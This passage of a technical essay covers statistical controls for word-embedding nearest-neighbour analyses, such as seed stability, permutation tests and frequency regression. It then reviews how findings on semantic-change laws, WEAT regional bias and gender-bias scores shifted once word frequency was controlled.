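| 20 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.25 |

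The conclusions are the same in every row. At k = 50, all eight associates of "grief" are among its neighbours and its score of 0.16 is the highest possible, so its falling scores do not mean that its neighbourhood is getting worse.

The best k may depend on the source of the list. Schiekiera and colleagues also asked their models for free associations and compared these with the hidden states, using neighbourhoods of 5 to 200 words. Overlap was highest, at 18%, for k = 5. When the models chose related words from a fixed set of candidates, overlap rose from 20% at k = 5 to 29% at k = 200. Chance explains some of this rise, since two random sets of 200 words from a vocabulary of 5,000 share about 4%. Free association seems to capture a word's few strongest relations, so a small k is a sensible default for lists based on norms. However, these associations came from models, and human ones may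 behave differently.

### Retraining with new seeds

A static model starts from random vectors, so training it twice on the same text gives different neighbours. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured this by comparing a word's ten nearest neighbours in two trained models, A and B:

stability(w) = (number of neighbours in both A and B) / 10

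They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*. For "international", only "metropolitan" and "national" were among the ten nearest neighbours every time. The three pairs of models shared three, four and five neighbours, an average stability of 40%. One model also listed "chairwoman" and "reinstallation", and another "glimmerglass", the name of an opera festival. A researcher with only one of these models could easily have come up with an explanation for such words.

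Rare words were unstable and very common words were mostly stable. Words of medium frequency varied greatly, so a target's frequency is a poor guide to how far one can trust its neighbours. Stability was about the same with 100 neighbours as with ten. The collections of text were small by current standards, and vectors from larger ones may be more stable.

Low stability doesn't necessarily affect the specificity score. If "loss" replaces "widow" among the neighbours of "grief", the score of "grief" stays the same, so it is better to measure the variation in the score directly. The researcher trains the model with, say, ten seeds, averages each word's score over the ten models and ranks the averages. The ten models do not count as ten independent tests, because the target, the list and the reference words are the same each time.

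Retraining a large language model is rarely possible, so the researcher can instead draw new sets of sentences for the contextual vectors or compare late checkpoints. These methods capture only part of the variation, since every checkpoint comes from the same random start.

### Testing a whole set of targets

A study may be about emotion words in general. Suppose it has 60 targets, each with its own associate list. The researcher scores every target on every list, which gives a table of 60 rows and 60 columns, and averages the 60 scores of targets on their own lists. A permutation test then shows whether this average is higher than it would be if the lists had nothing to do with the targets:

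1. Divide the targets into strata, groups with similar frequency and length.
2. Within each stratum, deal the lists out to the targets at random.
3. Look up the new scores in the table and average them.
4. Repeat this B times and count the b shuffles whose average is at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The strata ensure that words only exchange lists with matched words. If "grief" could receive the list of a very common word, the shuffles would pair words and lists that differ in frequency, while the real pairs might not, and the real average could be better because of frequency alone. Adding semantic class to the strata makes the test stricter, since "grief" then only exchanges lists with other emotion words. This test can have much more power than the rank test, but a pass would only show that the model distinguishes emotions in general, and it might not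 do so for "grief".

In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (October 2026), Wang, Qin and Liu show what a shuffle without frequency strata can leave unresolved. They took the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and extracted their vectors from two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. They divided the concepts into four domains, including "Nature & Motion" and "Socio-Cultural". For each pair of languages, they checked whether concepts close together in one were also close together in the other.

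They then shuffled the concept labels within each language and domain 2,000 times. In all 16 comparisons (two models, two ways of dividing the concepts and four domains), the languages matched better with the real labels than with any shuffled set. Each p-value is 1/2,001, or 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles allow.

This rules out a chance match, but the shuffles mixed common concepts with rare ones. If "one" and "two" are common words in most languages, and common words lie close together in the models, then frequency alone would make the real labels fit better than shuffled ones. Shuffling only among concepts of similar frequency would have tested this.

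### Many tests at once

Testing many targets separately makes at least one false positive likely. With 40 targets and a significance threshold of 0.05, two would pass on average even if no vector carried information specific to its word. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. With R reference words, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (R + 1), so no target can reach the corrected threshold with fewer than 799 reference words. There are far too few emotion words for that.

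The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the average share of false successes among all successes below a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position i at which the p-value is at most q × i/m, and accepts the first i targets. But with 19 reference words per target and q = 0.05, no target would be accepted unless all 40 beat every one of their reference words. When same-class words are scarce, it makes more sense to test the whole set of targets together and treat the results for individual words as descriptive.

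Each layer or setting tried also counts as a test. A researcher who wants to report the best of 32 layers can take each reference word's best score over the same 32 layers and rank the best score of "grief" among these, so that every word has the same number of chances to score well by luck.

### Miscalibrated tests and too few permutations

A test is miscalibrated if it gives false positives more often than its limit allows. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) describes how this can happen with word vectors. It tests whether one word has a broader meaning than another by comparing how widely their contextual vectors are spread. The obvious test pools the vectors of both words, divides them at random into two groups and compares the groups' spread.

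But the two words' vectors also differ in average direction. Each random group mixes vectors from both words, so it is more spread out than either word's own vectors. The shuffles therefore don't show what to expect from two equally broad words. Ehara therefore reflects one word's vectors before shuffling, so that both words have the same average direction. The reflection leaves the spread of each word unchanged.

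The reasoning is convincing, but the measured benefit is small. With the false-positive limit set at 1%, Ehara tested 300 pairs of words ten ranks apart in spread and counted any reported difference as a false positive. The ordinary test reported a difference for 12 pairs (4.0%) and the corrected test for 8 (2.7%), so both exceeded the limit. The two tests had the same false-positive rate at six of the ten rank gaps tested. In a further experiment with a limit of 5%, the ordinary test stayed below the limit, at 3.2–4.0%. The correction lowered this rate to 2.2–2.4%, but it also lowered the share of supposedly real differences that the test detected, from 6.4–9.0% to 4.4–6.2%.

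The best protection is to run the test on cases where the right answer is known. Ehara split the occurrences of a single word into two halves, which should have the same breadth, and examined the p-values. For a neighbourhood test, the researcher can give a word such as "oath" the associate list of an unrelated word, and repeat this for several hundred words, each with its own matched reference words. If clearly more than 5% of the tested words pass at the 0.05 level, something other than meaning is influencing the ranks.

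The number of shuffles limits a permutation test in two ways. It sets the smallest possible p-value, and it determines how much the result varies from run to run. If the true p-value is p, the standard error of the estimate is:

√( p × (1 − p) / B )

With 200 shuffles, an estimated p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.015, so another run could easily give 0.03 or 0.07. With 10,000 shuffles the standard error is 0.002. More shuffles take little extra time when they only look up scores in a table. Even Ehara's test, which has to average the vectors again after each shuffle, took 32 seconds for 20,000 shuffles on an ordinary processor and 1.4 seconds on a graphics processor. The rank test's precision depends instead on how many suitable words the language has.

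### Regression on frequency

Instead of choosing words as common as the target, one can include words of every frequency and estimate the effect of frequency with a regression:

score = a + b × Zipf value + c × length + d × (1 for the target, 0 for other words)

The coefficient d is the target's lead after adjustment. The adjustment uses words that matching discards. Matching excluded "fear" as too common and "remorse" as too rare to be reference words for "grief", and losing them matters when there are only 19 emotion words.

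Regression has the disadvantage of assuming a shape for the effect of frequency. The formula above treats a step from 2 to 3 on the Zipf scale the same as a step from 5 to 6. If the real relationship is curved, the adjustment will be wrong, especially for a target at the edge of the range. Matching doesn't need this assumption because it only compares words of similar frequency.

The two methods work well together because the regression can estimate how much a frequency mismatch affects the matched comparison. Suppose the regression finds that the score rises by 0.03 for each Zipf point, and the reference words are on average 0.3 points rarer than "grief". The mismatch then accounts for 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009 of the lead, less than a tenth of a neighbour when k = 10. If the two methods disagree, the most likely reason is that the regression relies on words very unlike the target.

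Zipf values from the wrong kind of text harm both methods. In a regression, they leave part of the effect of frequency in d.

The study of 81 languages shows that an adjustment can easily fail to correct for what it is meant to. Wang and colleagues' main finding is that languages agree more on relations among Socio-Cultural concepts, which include numerals, colours and tools, than on those among Nature & Motion concepts. On their scale, 0 means that two languages order the relations identically and 1 means that the orders are unrelated. Socio-Cultural concepts averaged 0.874 in mBERT and 0.922 in XLM-R-large, compared with 0.924 and 0.977 for Nature & Motion concepts. Frequency is an obvious alternative explanation, since words for numbers and colours are common.

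Wang and colleagues fit statistical models that included frequency. Words for more common concepts had more similar vectors across languages in both multilingual models. But they state that the statistical models do not show that the difference between the domains is independent of word frequency.

The frequency adjustment does not support the main claim, because it used a different outcome from the main analysis and applied English frequencies to every language. The main analysis compared relations among concepts, while the adjusted models compared the vectors for one concept at a time, such as the words for "green" in two languages. The English frequency of "snow" is also a poor guide to how common the Thai word for it is. With this adjustment, several of the estimated domain effects could not be distinguished from zero, but the change of outcome makes that hard to interpret too.

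### Variance partitioning

Frequency and meaning often predict the same similarities, and variance partitioning measures how much they overlap. The researcher takes many pairs of words and predicts each pair's cosine from frequency, from human association strength, and from both. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains:

only frequency = R²(both) − R²(association)

only association = R²(both) − R²(frequency)

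shared = R²(frequency) + R²(association) − R²(both)

Suppose, with invented figures, that frequency explains 12% of the variation, association 30% and the two together 35%. Then 5% belongs to frequency alone, 23% to association alone and 7% to both. Statistics can't divide the shared 7% any further, so the variation credited to meaning is 30% if a researcher includes all of the shared part and 23% if they assign it to frequency.

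Schiekiera and colleagues' data contain a real case of large overlap. Similarities derived from a model's choices among candidate words correlated at 0.43 with the similarities of its hidden states, so on their own they would explain roughly 18% of the variation in the latter. But FastText, BERT and the consensus of other language models already explained 56.9%. Adding the choices raised this by only about two percentage points, so most of what they revealed was common to many models.

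Variance partitioning describes a vocabulary, so it can't settle a claim about "grief". It can show which rival explanation deserves the closest matching.

A variable's units also affect its regression weight. Wendlandt and colleagues used a regression to explain why some words were more stable than others. Frequency is not in their list of the largest weights, although their plots show that common words are more stable. They entered frequency as a raw count, so its weight probably reflected the effect of a single extra occurrence. They warn that their weights are hard to compare because the variables have different ranges. Using Zipf values would have avoided much of this problem.

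### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a run in which the effect should disappear. For contextual vectors, the researcher can scramble the sentences. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) did this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, when they tested whether different language models arrange about 300 words in similar ways. They placed each word in six short prompts, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word. For the control, they pooled the words of all the prompts and redistributed them at random, which kept the vocabulary and the positions but made the prompts meaningless.

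The models agreed much more with the real prompts than with the scrambled ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Hu and colleagues compared whole arrangements of words, so their result doesn't show how much scrambling would change a list of ten neighbours.

The researcher can scramble the 50 natural sentences for "grief" in two ways. Shuffling the words within each sentence removes the grammar but keeps the topic, so a sentence about a funeral still contains "coffin". Exchanging words between the sentences of all the test words removes the topic too. If "grief" keeps its score of 0.60 under the first shuffle but drops to 0.20 under the second, many of its associates probably came from the topics of the sentences. The researcher shouldn't expect the score to fall to zero, because "grief" itself is still in the text and its input vector carries some meaning. The reference words' sentences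 have to be scrambled in the same ways, since only a change in the lead of "grief" over those words is relevant.

One can also vary the amount of scrambling. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. When they scrambled the word order of the definitions to varying degrees, the models' answers got worse, which shows that the models were not relying on vocabulary alone. A score that falls steadily with more scrambling is better evidence than a single comparison, because an accident of one scrambled version can't explain it.

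A positive control is a word that we expect to pass the test. One option might be "violin", with "bow", "strings" and "orchestra" as its listed associates and other instruments as reference words. If the test can't distinguish "violin" from "trumpet", the layer, the list or the code is probably at fault, and a failure for "grief" is little evidence that its neighbours don't reflect its meaning. The control should be about as hard to pass as the real test, with a similar frequency and a similar number of same-class reference words. An emotion word with distinctive associates, such as "jealousy" with "rival" and "affair", may therefore be a fairer choice than a musical instrument.

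Researchers can check the vectors themselves against human ratings, such as those in SimLex. Xu and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.78 with SimLex using vectors that Llama 3 70B derived from definitions, and 0.46 using FastText. A researcher who extracts vectors from the same model in the same way and gets 0.20 has made a mistake.

The researcher can also plant an effect of known size. They take the vector of a reference word such as "envy", mix in a little of the average vector m of the associates of "grief", and run the test on the result:

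v′ = (1 − λ) × v + λ × m

Raising λ from 0 in small steps shows how strong the connection must be before "envy" beats the other emotion words. If "envy" passes at λ = 0.1, the test is sensitive, and the failure of "grief" against its class is informative. If "envy" still fails at λ = 0.5, the test could have detected very little.

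## Published findings that changed when frequency was controlled

Researchers have used word vectors to draw conclusions about how languages change and how prejudiced texts are, but some of these conclusions no longer held when frequency was controlled. Most of the studies below date from 2016 to 2023 and used static vectors. They relied on the same cosine similarities used to find a word's nearest neighbours, though none examined the neighbours of a single word such as "grief".

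### Three laws of semantic change

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained separate vectors on each decade of historical text and rotated them to line up. They then measured how much a word had changed by comparing it with itself:

change(w) = 1 − cos(w in one decade, w in the next)

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) derived two laws of semantic change from six collections of text in four languages. The law of conformity states that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. The law of innovation states that, among equally common words, those with more senses change meaning faster.

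Their vectors did capture real changes. In the largest English collection, word2vec got the direction right for every known shift they tested, such as "broadcast" moving from sowing seeds to radio. The nearest neighbours also looked right. For "wanting", they were "lacking" and "deficient" in the 1900s, and "wanted" and "wishing" in the 1990s.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether the laws would also appear in text where no word could have changed meaning. They took five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999, 10 million for each year, and grouped them by decade. For the control, they shuffled the snippets among the decades, so that each "decade" was an even mix of the whole century. The words in each snippet stayed together, so shuffling changed only the dates assigned to a word's contexts. For a second control, they drew 30 random samples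 from the fiction of 1999 alone.

They first checked that the shuffling had worked. Words appeared to change less in the shuffled text than in the real text, and at the same rate in every decade, as they should if only noise remained. But words still appeared to change somewhat, and the amount depended on their frequency almost as strongly as in the real text.

| Result for the 10,000 most common words | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
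|---|---|---|
| Correlation between change and frequency | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variation in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Variation explained by frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Variation explained by frequency, uncompressed vectors | 8% | 0% |

The main cause is sampling noise. Suppose a word's true vector has length 1 and never changes, but each decade's estimate of it contains a random error with squared length s²/n, where n is the number of occurrences. The word will then appear to change by about:

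1 − 1 / (1 + s²/n)

If s² is 100 (an invented value), a word that occurs 100 times per decade appears to change by 0.50, and one that occurs 10,000 times per decade appears to change by 0.01. The rare word seems to change fifty times as much, although neither has changed.

Dubossarsky and colleagues proved a general version of this. For vectors of length 1 from independent samples of text, the average cosine distance between two vectors for the same word equals the total variance of their entries. For vectors of raw counts, this distance falls as the word becomes more common. They also showed that, under certain conditions, the distance rises with the word's number of senses, so noise can also produce the pattern described by the law of innovation.

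The correlation between apparent change and frequency depended heavily on how the vectors were built. Both groups used vectors of positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which record how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies predict, and then compressed each vector to 300 numbers. In the samples from 1999, the correlation was −0.915 for raw counts, −0.295 for PPMI, and −0.793 after compression, because compression distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common words. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for word2vec, though their proof about frequency covers only count vectors.

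A small part of the law of conformity still held. Frequency explained 11 percentage points more of the variation in the real text than in the shuffled text, and 8 points more with uncompressed vectors. The 11-point figure comes from a statistical model that gives each word its own baseline. Squaring the plain correlations gives 56% for both texts, so they show no difference without that model. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably affects how fast meanings change, but only a little.

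The results for the law of innovation were weaker. Adding the number of senses raised the explained variation by one percentage point in the real text and by four in the shuffled text, which is no evidence of an independent effect. A third law, which Dubossarsky and Grossman had themselves helped to propose in 2015, states that typical members of a category, such as "robin" among birds, change less than others. Frequency and typicality together explained 65% of the variation in the real text and 60% in the shuffled text, so this effect was also much smaller than originally claimed.

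Uncompressed vectors were the least distorted by frequency, but switching to them is not an easy remedy because they were also the worst at finding real change. Hamilton and colleagues used each method to list the ten English words that had changed most over the twentieth century. They judged seven of the ten changes to be genuine for word2vec, four for compressed PPMI, and only one for uncompressed PPMI.

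Some researchers have defended the laws. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, cites a finding that the law of conformity also holds between texts by different political actors or in different genres. But sampling noise would produce the same pattern between any two collections of text, so the finding supports the law only if the effect is larger than the effect between two random halves of one collection. The survey described the question as open.

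Later studies built a control for frequency into their methods. *Word Embeddings* (2020) re-examined the law of conformity by comparing historical text with a randomly composed corpus, using only words with at least 500 occurrences in each period. The method in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings* (2023) hides a word, uses a language model to predict the most likely replacements in each period, and compares the two sets of replacements instead of vectors, with a correction for frequency. On average, its results agreed with human judgements of change better than those of earlier methods, although the test sets were small.

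### Regional bias and the frequency of names

The word embedding association test (WEAT) measures whether a text associates one group more than another with good or bad qualities. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017, and it became a standard tool in social science. It needs two lists of words for the groups, A and B, and two lists of qualities. For each quality word w, one calculates:

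s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The score is then:

WEAT = sum of s over the pleasant words − sum of s over the unpleasant words

If A contains typically white American names and B typically Black American names, a positive score suggests that the text is biased against Black people.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested whether this score reflects the attitudes of the people who wrote the text. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. Many areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so they trained word2vec on about a million tweets from all areas and then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

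They compared each area's score with five other measures. Implicit bias came from a reaction-time test, explicit bias from ratings of how warmly people felt towards each group, and the next two measures from surveys of white respondents. The fifth was residential segregation. The table gives standardized regression coefficients, which are ordinary correlations when there are no controls. Asterisks mark results significant at the 0.05 level.

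| Control | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Usual social controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

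All five relations were significant both before and after van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, population, density, education, rural housing and region. But none was significant once they controlled for Black names' share of the name mentions in an area's tweets.

The explanation relies on people using pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cosine averages 0.3 between two common words and 0.1 for any other pair, whatever the words mean. In an area where white names are common in tweets and Black names are rare, a common pleasant word has s = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a rarer unpleasant word has s = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The WEAT score is then positive even if no tweet contained any prejudice. If both groups of names were common, s would be 0 for both kinds of word, and the score would also be 0.

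Black names are rare mostly in tweets from areas where few Black people live. The Black share of an area's population accounted for more than half of the variation in name frequency, and that share is also related to racial attitudes and segregation. The score could therefore predict those attitudes without measuring anything about how people wrote.

The negative coefficients should have been a warning, because they mean that areas with more "biased" tweets had less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action. One would expect a valid measure to show the opposite.

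This is good evidence that the WEAT score added little information beyond name frequency, but it doesn't prove that the tweets were free of bias. The control may also have removed a real relation, because name frequency is closely tied to the make-up of the population. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 with all three kinds of control, so name frequency explained no more of that relation than the usual social controls did. A more direct test would recalculate the scores after making the two groups of names equally common in the training text.

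Van Loon and colleagues used only word2vec, but the problem may extend beyond static vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan reported in 2021 that the bias against minority names measured in contextual models was highly correlated with how often the names appeared in the training text. Van Loon and colleagues found it worrying that an extensive set of ordinary social controls had failed to reveal the problem. They recommend including the names' frequencies in the analysis or using vectors that do not encode frequency.

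### Gender-bias scores

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, studied a simpler score of the same kind:

bias(x) = average cosine of x with female words − average cosine of x with male words

The female words were "she", "her", "woman" and five others, and the male words were their counterparts. A positive score means x leans female. Earlier researchers had used such scores to study stereotypes, and one group had found that the scores of occupations in historical texts tracked the share of women in each occupation.

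In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, the roughly 3,000 most common words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In a set of word2vec vectors, the 100 most common words leaned clearly male. Vectors newly trained on Wikipedia showed a similar pattern. The pattern might have reflected English usage, if common words appear more often in male contexts.

The pattern remained in shuffled Wikipedia text, which contains no stereotypes. With both methods, more common words leaned further male, and the effect was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. A likely reason is that Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million times. Common words have similar vectors whatever they mean, so they end up closer to the more common pronoun.

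The same study tried a score that uses no vectors. It is based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) and compares how often x appears near the two groups of words:

PMI bias(x) = log [ P(x | near female words) / P(x | near male words) ]

Suppose "nurse" makes up 3 in 10,000 of the words near female words and 1 in 10,000 of those near male words. The score is log 3, or about 1.1. Randomly deleting nine tenths of the sentences with male words would hardly change the score, because "nurse" would still make up about 1 in 10,000 of the words near the remaining male words.

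This score had no clear relation to frequency in either the real or the shuffled text. However, it leaned slightly male at every frequency even in the shuffled text, where it should have been zero. It also becomes noisy for rare words, and it only counts words that occur close together, so it can miss an association expressed through synonyms. Valentini, Rosati and Blasi (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, had shown that the score is approximately the logarithm of an odds ratio, so researchers can calculate confidence intervals for it. The score did about as well as scores from GloVe and word2vec in tests on the gender associations of occupations and names.

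In a later experiment, reported in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, the same group changed the frequency of one word and measured the effect on the scores. They used only the pair "she" and "he", and deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still occurred more than 3 million times. Because the deletions were random, "he" still appeared in the same kinds of context, so a good measure would have given nearly the same scores for the 4,384 words they tested.

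| Method | Effect on the scores as "he" became rarer |
|---|---|
| word2vec | common words leaned more female, others hardly changed |
| FastText | words of every frequency leaned more female |
| GloVe | common words leaned more female, rare words more male |

With GloVe, the size, order and sign of the gender scores all changed. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" leaned female, and more strongly than "hostess". "Lioness" leaned male and scored as more male than "wrestler" or "war". GloVe tends to place words of similar frequency together, so common words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he".

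The researchers obtained similar results beyond gender when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor". When they made "she" rarer instead of "he", frequency again changed the scores, but FastText behaved differently this time, and they had no explanation for it.

Texts may still contain gender stereotypes, and the scores may still contain information about them. With GloVe, the direction of the shift depended on a word's frequency, not on whether people consider it male or female. Comparing equally common words should therefore cancel much of the distortion, so a claim that "nurse" leans more female than an equally common occupation is safer than a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The researchers also suggest choosing female and male words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the two groups of words are equally common. Both are harder with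 long word lists.

### New words and their neighbourhoods

The two neologism studies by Ryskina and colleagues controlled for frequency from the start with matched control words. Their supply hypothesis is that new words fill gaps in meaning and so have few neighbours. Their demand hypothesis is that new words appear in topics of growing interest, so the neighbours of new words should be growing more common.

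In the 2020 study of published American English, Ryskina and colleagues found support for both ideas, though more for demand. New words had fewer neighbours on average than control words, and those neighbours were growing in frequency. "Renewables", for example, was near "synfuel" and "privatization", which writers used more towards the end of the period.

The evidence for the supply hypothesis depended on the choice of control words. The researchers used a regression to predict whether a word was new from its number of neighbours and the growth of its neighbourhood. When the control words had a stable frequency over time, growth was highly significant for every neighbourhood size, but the number of neighbours was significant at the 0.01 level only for the largest neighbourhoods. Its coefficient there was positive, contrary to the hypothesis, so at a given rate of growth a word with more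 neighbours was more likely to be new. Without the stability condition, the coefficient for the number of neighbours was negative wherever it was significant, as the hypothesis predicts. Across five random sets of these less restricted control words, that result was consistently significant only for medium-sized neighbourhoods.

The 2026 study repeated the comparison and added 260 million tweets. Ryskina and colleagues also tested contextual vectors from RoBERTa, averaged over many sentences. They measured growth by how steadily and how fast the neighbours' combined share of the text rose.

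| New words compared with control words | Published writing, word2vec | Published writing, RoBERTa | Twitter, word2vec | Twitter, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer neighbours | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neighbours' share rises more steadily | yes | yes | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Neighbours' share rises faster | yes | weaker evidence | yes | no, the reverse |

The supply hypothesis held in both kinds of text, but the demand hypothesis held clearly only in published writing. The difference may come partly from the data. The historical part of the book collection spans 18 decades, but the historical part of the Twitter collection spans only four years. Four values in random order will rise steadily one time in 24, so a steady rise over four years is very weak evidence of a trend. Twitter's users also changed, and a word may have spread there only because the group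 that used it joined in larger numbers.

Matching for frequency did not stop spelling from affecting RoBERTa's neighbourhoods. The nearest neighbours of "smol", a playful spelling of "small", were "smthin", "smtimes" and "smoooooth" instead of words like "cute". The tokenizer had split these unusual spellings into pieces, and words that shared pieces ended up close together. Creative spellings made up 13% of the new words on Twitter and less than 1% of those in published writing, while abbreviations made up 20% and 6% respectively. The reversed result for Twitter may therefore reflect tokenization rather than how new words arise.

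Rotation error may also explain part of the finding that new words have fewer neighbours. Both studies rotated only the new words' static vectors, because the control words' vectors came from the historical text itself. Rotation can't line up two spaces perfectly, and any error would lower a new word's cosines and so reduce its number of neighbours. The studies could have tested this by giving the control words rotated modern vectors too. The RoBERTa vectors needed no rotation and gave the same result, which makes the finding more credible, at least for published writing, where unusual spellings are rare.

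Neither study reports results without frequency matching, so they can't show how much the matching changed the results. They do show that an effect can remain after frequency matching and still depend on other choices, such as the type of vector or the history of the control words.

### Which control exposed the problem

| Finding | Control | Could neighbour lists have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
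| Laws of semantic change | text in which no change was possible | no |
| Regional anti-Black bias | name frequency added to a regression | unlikely |
| Gender-bias scores | shuffled text, then altered frequencies | only in extreme cases |
| Places where new words appear | matched control words | not for frequency, but for spelling |

Shuffled text was the most general control because it didn't require a correct guess about the cause. Any effect in text without change has to be an artefact, so Dubossarsky and colleagues would have noticed a false law even if something other than frequency had produced it. The regression in the Twitter study could expose only the variable the researchers thought to include, and all five relations remained significant with their first set of controls. Altering the frequency of "he" gave the most direct evidence of cause, but this method requires retraining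 the vectors.

Hamilton and colleagues read neighbour lists to help decide which changes were genuine. They found no reason for doubt in the lists for words like "wanting", because the artefact was a tendency across thousands of words for rarer ones to move further. Someone would have had to compare these lists with lists from a single year's text to see how much they varied without any change in meaning.

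The bias scores average many cosines, most of them between words that are not close neighbours. A list of the ten words nearest to a name would probably not have shown that the name was slightly closer to rare words overall. The ranking of words by gender score looked wrong, with "war" leaning more female than "hostess", only after the researchers had made "he" far rarer than "she". At the real frequencies, common words leaned male, which looked like a plausible fact about society.

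Reading the lists of neighbours helped only for "smol", because its neighbours "smthin" and "smtimes" visibly share letters with it.
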